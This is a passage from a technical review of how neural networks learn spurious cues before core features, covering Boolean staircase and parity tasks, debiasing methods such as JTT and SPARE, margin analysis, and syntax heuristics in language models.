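The division between cue neurons and core neurons also appeared in a four-layer network trained on staircases. Core neurons in one hidden layer received input mainly from core neurons in the layer below, and cue neurons mainly from cue neurons.

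### Methods that find minority examples early

Some methods for removing a cue's influence rely on the network learning the two features in separate phases. On the plateau, the network's mistakes are exactly the minority-group examples, so a researcher could stop training there and use the mistakes to rebalance the data without labelling the cue.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a method in *Just Train Twice* (JTT). The method trains a first network for a limited number of steps and lists the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second network on the same data with each listed example repeated several times. If the list is exactly the minority group at ρ = 0.9, including each listed example nine times makes the two groups equal in size. The first network must stop early because it may otherwise memorise every example, which would leave the list empty.

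On Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over standard training and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The worst-group gain closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO. JTT still needs a small validation set with group labels to choose the stopping time and the number of repeats, and Liu and colleagues found these labels essential.

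SPARE ("separate early and resample") uses the network's outputs instead of its mistakes. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, cluster the examples of each class by the network's output, usually after one or two epochs, then sample more often from small clusters and less often from large ones. The table gives the worst-group accuracies (%) they report.

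| Data set | Standard training | JTT | SPARE | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, five classes, 99.5% in the usual colour | 0.0 | 74.5 | 83.0 | 78.5 |
| Waterbirds | 62.6 | 83.1 | 91.6 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 47.7 | 81.5 | 90.3 | 88.9 |
| UrbanCars | 28.4 | 55.8 | 76.9 | 75.2 |

UrbanCars has two cues, the background and an object near the car. JTT tended to reduce reliance on one cue but increase reliance on the other. SPARE largely avoided this.

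SPARE's theoretical support comes from a two-layer network that is nearly linear early in training. Each input is the sum of a core direction, a cue direction and noise. During this early phase, the cue's contribution to the output grows in proportion to the number of training steps, the square of the cue's strength, and the difference between how many examples of each class contain the cue. The core feature may also contribute, but it adds the same amount to every example of a class, so outputs within a class differ because of the cue and the noise. The clusters match the groups if the majority is sufficiently larger than the minority.

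This argument allows the network to use the core feature early on, but it requires every example of a class to show that feature in the same way. A staircase breaks this condition. The first bit of a 14-term staircase matches the label only about 60% of the time, so a network that has learned only this bit gives different outputs to examples of the same class for reasons unrelated to the cue. The theory also doesn't cover parity cues of two or more bits, because an almost linear network can't compute them.

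### A test on harder cues

Qiu and colleagues tested whether JTT and SPARE find the minority group. They paused the first network after each epoch, collected the examples that each method flagged, and calculated the Jaccard score. This score is the number of examples in both the flagged set and the minority group, divided by the number in either. Among 60,000 examples at ρ = 0.9, a method that flagged all 6,000 minority examples and 6,000 majority examples would score 0.5, and one that flagged every example would score 0.1.

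Both methods identified the minority group on parity data and on image sets with a much easier cue. They did badly on the two hard tasks described earlier, the 10-term staircase cue with a 14-term core feature and the images with trucks or cars as the cue and cats or dogs as the core feature. On these, the highest Jaccard score at any epoch was below 0.5. Qiu and colleagues then trained a second network on the best set of flagged examples from any epoch, which favors the methods because a researcher without group labels could not tell which set was best. Worst-group accuracy still did not improve. It was 42% on the staircase task and 53% on the images, where guessing would give 50%.

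The first terms of the two functions explain the staircase result. At ρ = 0.9, the first bit of the 10-term cue and the first bit of the 14-term core feature both have a correlation of about 0.2 with the label. Nothing favors learning the cue's bit first, so the network's early mistakes include many majority examples on which the first core bit is misleading.

JTT and SPARE therefore work best when the cue is much easier than the core feature. Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks favour such methods because they contain such easy cues. They also found low overlap scores on real data sets such as MultiNLI and CivilComments, where JTT still improved worst-group accuracy. Repeating difficult examples may help even if most of them don't belong to the minority group.

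Qiu and colleagues suggest that simply balancing the classes does about as well on real data. Yang and colleagues' results don't support this for CelebA, where class balancing gave a worst-group accuracy of 46.1%, slightly below standard training and far below either method.

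## Whether the network drops the cue afterwards

After a network has learned the core feature, it no longer needs the cue to classify any training example. Whether it has dropped the cue depends on what we measure. The hidden layer may still encode the cue, so that a new last layer can recover it. The output may still give the cue some weight. The cue may also still change predictions, so that reversing it makes some right answers wrong. The cue can remain in the hidden layer and the output without changing any prediction. For example, if the core margin is 4 and the cue margin is 1, every example is classified correctly even when the cue points to the wrong class.

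In Qiu and colleagues' experiments on Boolean data, networks eventually fitted the core function perfectly when fresh examples were unlimited, so the cue no longer changed their predictions. But in a trained parity network, the cue neurons still had nearly two thirds of the average output weight of the core neurons. A new last layer could also still decode the cue as long as ρ was high.

### Cue neurons and core neurons

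The Boolean networks can keep both features because different neurons learn them. For image networks, Qiu and colleagues counted the neurons that a refitted last layer uses for each feature. They also removed the neurons used for both features and measured how well the rest could predict each one.

| Data set | Core neurons | Cue neurons | Neurons in both sets | Core correlation, before and after removing shared neurons | Cue correlation, before and after |
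|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 0.834, 0.779 | 0.826, 0.816 |
| Domino images | 86 | 81 | 5 | 0.804, 0.800 | 1, 1 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 0.814, 0.792 | 0.578, 0.542 |

Neither feature depends much on the shared neurons. The last hidden layer of the network used for Waterbirds and the domino images has 2,048 neurons, so two unrelated sets of these sizes would share about five neurons on Waterbirds and three on the domino images by chance. The two features therefore overlap no more than unrelated ones would, but this doesn't show that training separates them.

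### The decoded cue over the course of training

Qiu and colleagues followed the cue through training by refitting the last layer to predict the cue instead of the core feature. They tracked the resulting decoded cue correlation at several agreement rates, using a 4-bit parity cue and a 10-bit core parity.

At high ρ, the decoded cue correlation stayed high once the network had learned the cue, even after long training. The total weight of the cue neurons also stayed high in both layers, even with a regularisation penalty added to the loss. At a ρ of about 0.6, both quantities fell as the network learned the core feature. In both cases, the network stopped improving on the cue at about the time its core correlation overtook its cue correlation.

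Qiu and colleagues describe the decline at 0.6 as a kind of forgetting. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill by training on new data, because here the data never change. They also note that forgetting is not always desirable. Some correlated features are useful, and a researcher might preserve them by freezing the neurons that encode them.

### The best cue margin once the core feature is known

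The loss shows why the agreement rate matters. In the two-margin model used earlier to estimate the delay, the network's output is the core feature multiplied by γc plus the cue multiplied by γs, and the best γs is the one at which the majority and minority groups push equally hard. Writing c for e^(γc) and u for e^(γs), and clearing the fractions, turns this condition into a quadratic equation:

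(1 − ρ) · c · u² − (2ρ − 1) · u − ρ · c = 0.

Its positive root is

u = [2ρ − 1 + √((2ρ − 1)² + 4ρ(1 − ρ)c²)] / [2(1 − ρ)c].

At γc = 0, c is 1 and the square root equals 1, so u = ρ / (1 − ρ), the best output for a network that has learned only the cue. As γc grows, u approaches √(ρ / (1 − ρ)), the limit found earlier. The best γs therefore falls from log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) toward half that value but never below it.

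| ρ | Best γs at γc = 0 | At γc = 1 | At γc = 2 | At γc = 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.57 | 1.28 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.65 | 2.92 | 2.39 | 2.30 |

Substituting one entry back into the original condition confirms the formula. At ρ = 0.9, γc = 4 and γs = 1.12, the majority group's push is 0.9 × 0.0059 and the minority group's is 0.1 × 0.053, both about 0.0053.

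Qiu and colleagues do not give this closed form in their paper. They found the best γs numerically and plotted it. Under their loss, the best γs approaches half the log-odds as γc goes to infinity, not 0 as their text says. When γc is infinite, the loss is zero for every finite γs, so 0 is only as good as any other value. Their practical conclusion still holds and is a little stronger. They argue that the cue survives because training always stops at a finite γc, but under this loss the cue would keep its margin however long training lasted.

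The cue survives because it still lowers the loss. When γc is large, the loss is approximately

e^(−γc) · [ρ · e^(−γs) + (1 − ρ) · e^(γs)].

The bracket equals 1 if the network ignores the cue and 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)) if it uses the best γs. At ρ = 0.9 the second value is 0.6, so dropping the cue would raise the loss by two thirds, about as much as reducing the core margin by 0.5. At ρ = 0.99, dropping it would multiply the loss by about five. At ρ = 0.6 the second value is 0.98, so dropping it would raise the loss by only 2%.

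This effect helps explain why the cue fades at 0.6 and stays at 0.9. A weak cue has a small margin, and the loss does little to maintain it. The hidden layer follows the output because SGD with small steps changes the square of a ReLU neuron's output weight and the squared length of its input weights, including its offset, by equal amounts. A neuron that loses output weight therefore loses input weight too. This account is plausible but incomplete. The best margin halves at every ρ, and the calculation does not show how small a margin must become before a new last layer fails to decode the cue.

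The last-layer experiments described earlier agree with the calculation. After refitting on data that still contained the cue, the cue neurons had 28% of the average weight of the core neurons, compared with only about 2% after refitting on balanced data, where the best γs is 0. Refitting on the data with the cue could have removed the cue entirely but left part of it, so slow unlearning cannot be the only reason that cues persist.

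### Clear examples and unclear ones

A network with these margins can have a perfect core correlation and still depend on the cue. For example, suppose ρ = 0.9, the core margin is 4 and the cue margin is 1.12. The core part outputs 4 when the core feature is clear, but it may output less when a digit is blurred or a branch hides half the bird. The table shows the total margin as the core part's output falls.

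| Core part's output for the true class | Margin if the cue agrees | Margin if the cue disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.12 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 3.12 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 2.12 | −0.12 |
| 0 | 1.12 | −1.12 |

The network classifies clear examples correctly whatever the cue. Once the core part's output falls below 1.12, the prediction follows the cue. When the core part outputs zero, the network assigns a probability of about 75% to the class that the cue indicates.

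Tests on Boolean strings never reveal how a remaining cue affects predictions when the core evidence is weak, because every string determines its parity exactly. Photographs often contain weak core evidence, so a test set of clear images can miss a cue that affects predictions in use. A cue stronger at test time than any in training would also influence predictions. If the cue part's output grew in proportion to the cue's strength, a cue four times as strong would outweigh even a core output of 4.

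### Why cue neurons do not become core neurons

Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a network's cue neurons get no gradient toward the core feature, so training does not convert them to it.

When a neuron's cue weights are large enough, the cue bits alone determine whether it is active. The gradient on its weight for a core bit xⱼ is an average, over the examples that activate it, of the label times xⱼ times the strength of the example's push. Majority examples with the same cue bits all have the same label, and if the core part is equally confident on every string, they all push with the same strength. They also have the same core parity, but fixing the product of two or more bits leaves each bit equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the contributions from xⱼ = +1 and xⱼ = −1 cancel. The same holds for the minority examples, so the gradient is exactly zero.

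Qiu and colleagues' condition is that the absolute values of the core weights add up to less than each cue weight. For a one-bit cue, this is enough to prevent the core bits from bringing the neuron's sum to zero. For example, ten core weights of 0.05 add up to 0.5, so they cannot cancel a cue weight of 1.

For a cue of several bits, the condition must be stronger. Two cue weights of 1 cancel whenever the two cue bits differ, which happens in half of all strings. On those strings the core bits determine whether the neuron is active, however small their weights are, so the cancellation argument fails and the neuron can get a core gradient. It is enough to require that the combined contribution of the cue bits and the offset always exceeds the total of the core weights. The irrelevant bits, which the lemma leaves out, can also bring a neuron near its cut-off. LaBonte and Muthukumar's formula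 for the core push includes this effect.

The Boolean experiments are consistent with the lemma, since almost all the cue neurons kept their weights concentrated on the cue bits. The loss also does little to change these neurons' cue weights, because at the best γs the majority group's gradient on those weights balances the minority group's.

### How slowly the cue's share shrinks

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies whether the cue persists in a simpler setting, where both features are equally easy to learn. Each input has two numbers. The first equals the label, and the second is a cue that has the same sign as the label in a fraction ρ of inputs. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results.

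The four possible inputs form the corners of a rectangle. The max-margin classifier, which keeps the greatest distance from the nearest example, splits the rectangle down the middle and ignores the cue. This holds at any ρ below 1, because the number of examples at each corner does not affect the distance. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to this classifier if training continues forever. But when Nagarajan and colleagues trained on 2,048 examples, the cue's share of the weights seemed to level off, at a higher value for a higher ρ.

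Their theorem shows that the ratio of the cue part's output to the core part's shrinks only as 1 / log t, where t is the training time. The bounds on this ratio contain a factor that is 0 at ρ = 0.5 and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The proof uses exact gradients in continuous time and the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss on confident predictions.

The two-margin calculation gives the same rate for this task. The cue margin settles at half the log-odds, while the core margin grows roughly as log t. For ρ = 0.9 and a cue of size 1, the numbers are these:

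| Training time (steps × learning rate) | Core margin | Cue margin | Cue margin divided by core margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1 million | 13.3 | 1.10 | 0.083 |
| 1 trillion | 27.1 | 1.10 | 0.041 |

In this task, the network keeps the cue, but the cue's relative contribution shrinks because the cue margin stays fixed while the core margin grows. Halving the ratio requires squaring the training time. Qiu and colleagues' remark would be right if γs meant the cue's share of the output.

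To test this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a control set with two copies of every image, one with an agreeing cue and one with a disagreeing cue. They then made a second set by duplicating the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one (ρ ≈ 0.91). The two sets differed only in how often each copy appeared. Networks trained on the second set were more vulnerable to test-time changes in the cue's strength or its correlation with the label. This held for a fully connected network on handwritten digits and a deeper network on CIFAR-10 photographs, though overall accuracy on the photographs was low because that set had only 5,000 distinct images.

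Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a case in which even endless training would not stop the classifier from using the cue. They observed on handwritten digits and photographs that a linear classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples, perhaps because a larger set contains more unusual ones. Small weights on the core feature can therefore fit the small minority group, but fitting the whole data set with the core feature alone takes much larger weights. As a result, the classifier with the smallest total weight uses the cue to help fit the majority and modest core weights to fit the minority.

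For a cue of size 1, they prove that the cue's weight is at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1, where r is the size of the core weights needed for the minority divided by the size needed for all the data. If r is 1/16, the cue's weight is at least 0.5, and if r is 0.9, it is at most about 0.11. In the complete Boolean distribution, the minority needs core weights as large as the full data does, because every setting of the core bits occurs with every setting of the cue bits. In a small fixed sample or a set of photographs, the minority may need smaller ones.

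### Colour first, digit shape later

Some networks come to rely less on the cue as training continues. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in images whose colour matched the class 90% of the time. The networks relied on colour early in training and mainly on the digit later. Adding random noise to the images increased their reliance on colour, even though the noise carried no information about the class. Using smaller batches reduced their reliance on colour.

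Li and colleagues trained one network on the whole data set at every step and another on batches of 128. Both reached 100% training accuracy. When the examples' gradients were projected onto their main directions of variation, they still separated by colour after full-batch training but by digit class after small-batch training. Test accuracy on data with the same mix of colours was 97.10% for full batches and 98.06% for small ones, while a network that used only colour would score 90%. Even if every error fell on the minority group, accuracy on that group would be about 71% for full batches and 81% for small ones, so both networks had learned a lot about the digits.

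This experiment shows that the digit can displace colour as the main influence on training, but not that the network forgets colour. A feature can disappear from the main directions of the gradients and still be decodable. When Li and colleagues refitted the last layer of a network with 32 neurons, three neurons carried the digit class and a fourth carried the colour.

They explain the effect of noise with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread in a population. In their model, each training example is a player that trains either the core part or the cue part of the network, and the strategy that reduces the example's loss more spreads. They prove that, under their assumptions, every example ends up training the cue part with full-batch training and the core part with small batches.

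Their theory assumes that separate core and cue parts already exist and that training minimises the squared loss. The choice of loss matters a good deal here. With labels of ±1, the squared loss in the two-margin model is

ρ · (1 − γc − γs)² + (1 − ρ) · (1 − γc + γs)²,

and the best γs is (2ρ − 1) · (1 − γc). This falls to 0 as γc reaches 1, so a network trained on the squared loss has a reason to drop the cue completely. Under the logistic loss it has no such reason.

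The theory's account of noise in the data also depends on Li and colleagues' assumption that noise makes all learning fade exponentially, at a rate τ. The total amount of learning is then proportional to 1/τ, which is 3.3 units at τ = 0.3 and 1.25 at τ = 0.8. In their simulations, the cue part starts well ahead, and the core part overtakes it only at the lower τ. In this model, then, a cue keeps its lead if learning stops too soon, much as it would on a limited data set. In the image experiments, noise may also have made the digit's shape harder to read than its colour, which a network can average over many pixels.

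### Large learning rates

Barsbey and colleagues report that a larger learning rate weakens a network's dependence on cues. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 neurons each on the parity data of Qiu and colleagues at ρ = 0.9, stopping at 100% training accuracy. Accuracy on balanced test data rose with the learning rate. They found the same on coloured digits and other image sets, and with several architectures.

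They also tracked which parts of the input influenced the predictions of two networks trained on coloured digits, one with a learning rate of 0.001 and the other with 0.1. Both networks relied on colour early in training, but only the one trained at 0.1 later shifted to the digit.

In their explanation, a large learning rate makes the weights and outputs grow quickly while the network is predicting from the cue, so the network becomes very confident, including on minority examples, where it is wrong. They prove that if a network predicts from the cue and its outputs are multiplied by a factor k, the ratio of the minority group's loss to the majority's grows without limit as k increases.

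At ρ = 0.9, the best output for a network that uses only the cue is 2.2. At that output, the minority group accounts for 71% of the loss, and the two groups' gradients on the cue's weights are equal and opposite. If the output overshoots to 4.4, the minority accounts for 98% of the loss and its gradient is nine times as large as the majority's, so the next step shrinks the cue's contribution.

Barsbey and colleagues suggest that such large steps repeatedly reset the cue neurons. At small learning rates, the outputs grow slowly, and the network can keep its cue neurons while it memorises the minority examples. In support, they found that accuracy on balanced data correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from minority examples during training.

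The two-margin model supports only part of this account. Overshooting pushes the cue margin down, but it also lowers the total push on the core weights, from 0.18 per example at an output of 2.2 to 0.11 at 4.4, so the overshoot itself does not speed up learning of the core feature. The benefit would have to come afterwards, when the large steps have cut the cue margin back and the examples push harder again. The correlation with the minority's share of the loss fits this sequence but does not establish it. The reset is Barsbey and colleagues' interpretation, and they did not observe it in individual neurons.

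Barsbey and colleagues' results still limit how far the persistence of the cue in the Boolean experiments generalises. Qiu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, and their checks on the Boolean data varied the weight decay and network depth. A larger learning rate might have weakened the cue neurons. The data also differed. Qiu and colleagues tracked the decoded cue mainly on fresh examples, whereas Barsbey and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy on fixed sets, where a network can memorise the minority examples. Better accuracy on balanced data also shows only that the cue changes fewer predictions. A network trained at a large learning rate could still encode the cue in its hidden layer, and measuring the decoded cue correlation at several learning rates would show whether it does.

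## Simple heuristics before syntax in language models

A version of the same problem arises in language models, which learn by predicting words in text. An English verb agrees in number with its subject, which is often also the nearest noun before the verb. A model can therefore choose correctly between "walk" and "walks" in many sentences by matching the number of the nearest noun. Researchers call this a linear rule because it depends only on word order. The hierarchical rule, which finds the subject from the sentence's grammatical structure, is right in every sentence. Here the nearest noun's number is the spurious cue, and the subject's number is the core feature. Similarly, a model comparing two sentences can guess that they mean the same thing if they share most of their words.

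### Two rules that fit the same training sentences

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) gives examples from two artificial tasks. In one, the model changes a sentence from the past to the present tense, and in the other it turns a statement into a question.

| Task | Sentence | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense, training | My zebra behind the peacock smiled | smiles | smiles |
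| Tense, test | My zebra behind the peacocks smiled | smile | smiles |
| Question, training | My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait | starts with "Does" | starts with "Does" |
| Question, test | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move | starts with "Doesn't" | starts with "Does" |

Both rules give the right answer on every training example in these tasks, so the agreement rate ρ is 1. Their answers differ only on the test sentences.

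In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers on 100,000 examples of each task, using ten random seeds per depth and 300,000 training steps. Accuracy on new sentences of the training kind levelled off early. Earlier researchers had stopped training at about that point and reported accuracies below 20% on the separating sentences. Murty and colleagues trained for longer, and at the best depth the average accuracy on those sentences rose from under 40% to almost 90% for questions, where they scored only the first word, and from under 50% to almost 80% for tense. Very shallow and very deep networks rarely improved in this way. Accuracy also improved late on a third task, predicting closing brackets in nested strings, during 400,000 steps of training.

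At ρ = 1, the training answers do not favour the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues found that centre-embedded statements, which have a clause between the subject and its verb, do favour it. These statements appear in a second task in the question data, in which the model repeats a statement. Qin and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of several versions of the data. Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 learned the hierarchical rule. When all the repeated statements were centre-embedded, most did. Their explanation is that short runs of words predict the verb badly after an embedded clause, so tracking sentence structure helps a model predict such sentences.

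The copying task may therefore supply counterexamples that the question task lacks, but counterexamples can't be the whole explanation. In the tense task, every training sentence fits both rules, whether or not it is centre-embedded. Yet when Qin and colleagues raised the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 50%, most networks went from failing to succeeding on sentences that separate the two rules. The additional centre-embedded sentences seem to have changed which rule was easier to learn.

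Whether the hierarchical rule develops depends on the data. In one experiment in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), only the linear rule fitted the whole training set, and accuracy on the separating sentences stayed at 0%. A search of the trained network found no smaller network inside it that followed the hierarchical rule and still fitted the training sentences.

Showing that the linear rule delays the hierarchical one requires a baseline in which the linear rule is uninformative, and Murty and colleagues did not train one. Qin and colleagues come closest, concluding that the slow switch happens when the data mix sentences that favour each rule, and that without this mixture a network learns one of the rules immediately. This supports a delay, although they varied the mix of sentence types, not the agreement rate.

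With mixed data, many networks never settled. Their accuracy stayed perfect on ordinary sentences but swung up and down on the separating sentences during training. The question networks that did settle ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy on the separating sentences. When the copied statements had fewer than five different sentence structures, networks memorised them. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, it reliably settled on a rule.

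### The order of learning in natural text

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 training snapshots of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the probability each model gave a word with the word's overall frequency and with its n-gram probability, which is how often it follows the preceding n − 1 words. Early in training, the models' predictions mostly followed word frequency. They then came to resemble n-gram probabilities for two-word sequences, then three-word, and so on up to five. The pattern was the same in transformers and two other architectures.

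When word frequency had the most influence, frequency, five-word probability and similarity in meaning to the context together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. This share later fell but never dropped below half, even in the largest model. The models also continued to give common words more probability than the five-word statistics justified, much as the Boolean networks continued to give the cue some weight in their output.

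This order resembles a staircase, since each step adds one word of context to the last one. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, found a similar order in transformers trained on sequences with a tree structure. The networks learned correlations at longer and longer distances, one level of the tree at a time.

However, models trained on other artificial languages learn in a different order. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), models learned broad categories of words before the subcategories within them, even when the order of the categories in the sentences was changed. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, found that models learned the parts of a grammar in parallel instead of mastering the simple parts first. Training on one part of the grammar beforehand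 improved final performance only when the model was tiny relative to the grammar. "Simple before complex" therefore describes how models learn n-gram statistics better than how they learn grammar as a whole.

### Suppressing attention to syntactic neighbours

The studies above only observe the order in which models learn. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened in that order, using BERT, a 12-layer transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained it on Wikipedia and books with 15% of the words hidden, using three random seeds per setting.

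A transformer combines information from different words through attention heads, each of which assigns weights to the other words in the text. In a trained BERT, some heads specialise in grammatical relations. One may link verbs to their objects, and another may link nouns to their adjectives. Chen and colleagues measured this specialisation in three steps:

1. For each word and each head, they took the other word with the largest attention weight, in either direction, as the head's guess at the word's grammatical parent.
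2. For each type of relation, they kept the head that guessed best.
3. They calculated the share of correct guesses on 1,000 newspaper documents.

They measured grammatical ability separately, using 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, and the model is correct if it scores the acceptable one higher.

The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Attention to syntactic neighbours jumped at the start of this fall and then levelled off. Grammatical accuracy rose sharply soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling. This order suggests that grammatical ability depends on the attention pattern, but doesn't prove it.

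Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words:

loss = word-prediction loss + λ · (sum, over linked pairs of words, of the largest attention weight between them).

A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative λ promotes it. Another experiment suppressed the pattern for only the first part of training. The table gives the word-prediction loss and the grammatical accuracy.

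| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Accuracy at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | Accuracy at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training removed the jump in grammatical accuracy, which is good evidence that the pattern matters for grammar. Promoting it lowered the loss early in training but raised it later.

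In this experiment, syntactic attention is itself the simple strategy that the network learns early. When the pattern was suppressed, the loss dropped suddenly at about 6,000 steps, far earlier than in normal training. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to an alternative strategy that uses distant words. The suppressed networks improved at using long contexts before short ones, the reverse of the n-gram order above, and they attended less to nearby words.

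Each strategy interfered with the other. Suppressing syntactic attention with a penalty let the network learn the alternative sooner. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty early enough, syntactic attention developed faster and more strongly than usual, but when they removed it after the alternative had developed, the usual jump in syntactic attention never occurred. Networks did worst when the penalty ended in the middle of the 6,000-step drop.

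Letting syntactic attention develop at its normal time did the network little harm. Suppressing it briefly gave an early advantage of only 0.02 in the loss, which was no longer statistically significant at 300,000 steps. This resembles the delay in Boolean networks with unlimited data, which eventually catch up. After long suppression, by contrast, syntactic attention failed to develop, which is more like a permanent block. But the penalty used to suppress it may have affected more than syntax, because it acts on every head that links grammatically related words, whatever else that head does. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation between syntactic attention and grammatical accuracy across 25 other BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, so differences in how strongly the pattern develops may matter little once it is present.

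### Later solutions that reuse early heuristics

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) asked whether a network replaces its early heuristic or builds on it. They fine-tuned a pretrained BERT on MultiNLI, the sentence-inference task described earlier. The word-overlap heuristic does well on this task but fails on pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", which contain the same words but differ in meaning. Accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off long before accuracy on these misleading pairs rose.

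One possible explanation is that the network contains separate subnetworks, one for the heuristic and one for the better solution, which compete until one wins. To test this, Bhaskar and colleagues removed attention heads from the trained network in many different ways while keeping its behaviour on ordinary pairs as similar as possible. With half the components removed, 12 pruned subnetworks came within 3 points of the full model on ordinary pairs but differed widely on misleading ones. With 70% removed, the subnetworks still got about 75% of ordinary pairs right but failed on almost all the misleading ones.

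The same nine heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that relied entirely on the heuristic. The overlap expected by chance was far below one head. Four of the nine attend to words that occur in both sentences of a pair. All nine were present just before the network began to improve on misleading pairs. As it improved, the number of components it needed rose sharply, whereas a switch to a more compact rival subnetwork should have reduced it.

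Bhaskar and colleagues then removed heads from the full model:

| Heads removed | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with subject and object swapped | Pairs with a clause embedded under a verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.4% |
| one head outside the nine (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 34.1% |
| one of the nine, in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 12.7% |
| three of the nine, in layers 2 to 4 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 4.7% |

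Removing the three heads that detect repeated words made the network worse on the pairs that the heuristic gets wrong, so the later solution depends on these heads. Without them, accuracy on swapped pairs was 3.6%, which means the network still judged almost all of those pairs by word overlap. The three heads therefore can't be the only source of the heuristic answer. They seem to provide information that later heads need to correct it.

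This is the best evidence in language models that an early heuristic can be a step towards the later solution. But it concerns what the finished network uses, not how long the network took to learn it. Bhaskar and colleagues did not train a network without those heads to see whether it would learn more slowly. Pretraining may also have built the heads before the task began, since all subnetworks on a second task, recognising duplicate questions, shared eight heads, and five of those were among the nine. The team found similar results in two other pretrained models but warns that models with 7 billion parameters or more may behave differently.

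### Two strategies in in-context learning

Strategies can also share some parts of a network while competing for others. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a case involving in-context learning, where a model uses examples in its input to solve a task without changing its weights. They trained a two-layer transformer on short sequences, each with two labelled images of handwritten characters followed by an unlabelled one. One of the labelled images always showed the same character as the unlabelled one, and each character kept the same label throughout training.

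A network can solve every training sequence with either of two strategies. In in-context learning, it finds the matching image in the sequence and copies its label. In the other strategy, it learns which label belongs to the character and copies that label from the sequence, whatever image it is attached to. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning, and this report calls it the memory strategy. To see which strategy a network was using, they swapped the two labels in the sequence so the strategies gave opposite answers.

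The network used in-context learning first. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, and the memory strategy gradually took over. The change happened almost entirely in the first layer, where the heads switched from attending to the previous item to attending to the item itself. The second layer, which finds the right label and copies it, barely changed.

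Three experiments separate sharing from competition:

- **Starting from scratch.** When Singh and colleagues changed the labels from sequence to sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network got stuck on a long plateau. In-context learning therefore emerged more easily when the memory strategy was also available.
- **Borrowing the second layer.** On the same data, the network learned quickly if they gave it a frozen second layer from a network that had ended up using the memory strategy. A second layer from a network trained only on the memory strategy also worked, but only if it came from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences of training.
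- **Starting from the memory strategy.** Once a network had fully learned the memory strategy, further training on the original data did not produce in-context learning.

Singh and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a small model in which each strategy is a product of three vectors. In-context learning needs a, b and c, and the memory strategy needs d, b and c. The loss is

(error of in-context learning + μ) × (error of the memory strategy) + α · |a|² · |d|².

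The shared vectors b and c represent the second layer. The last term penalizes having both a and d, which represent the two uses of the first layer. Because d has 160 entries and a has 20, the network learns a sooner. A positive μ makes the memory strategy better in the long run, so a rises early and then falls back to zero. With μ = 0, the network keeps the strategy it learns faster. This suggested changing the data so that in-context learning was no longer worse in the long run. When the matching image was identical to the unlabelled one, in-context learning persisted, including in a 12-layer transformer.

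The mechanism may not be general. According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), in-context learning can also disappear in a one-layer transformer, which has no such pair of layers to share. The paper attributes this to a trade-off between how well a solution fits the data and how complex it is.

### How well the Boolean theory fits

The nearest-noun rule is the heuristic most like a cue on separate inputs. When the nearest noun isn't the subject, learning to copy its number doesn't help a model find the subject. By the criterion for whether a cue helps, this rule should therefore mostly hinder learning of subject agreement. But both rules require knowing whether a noun is plural and which verb form goes with it, so a model that has learned the nearest-noun rule only has to learn which noun to use.

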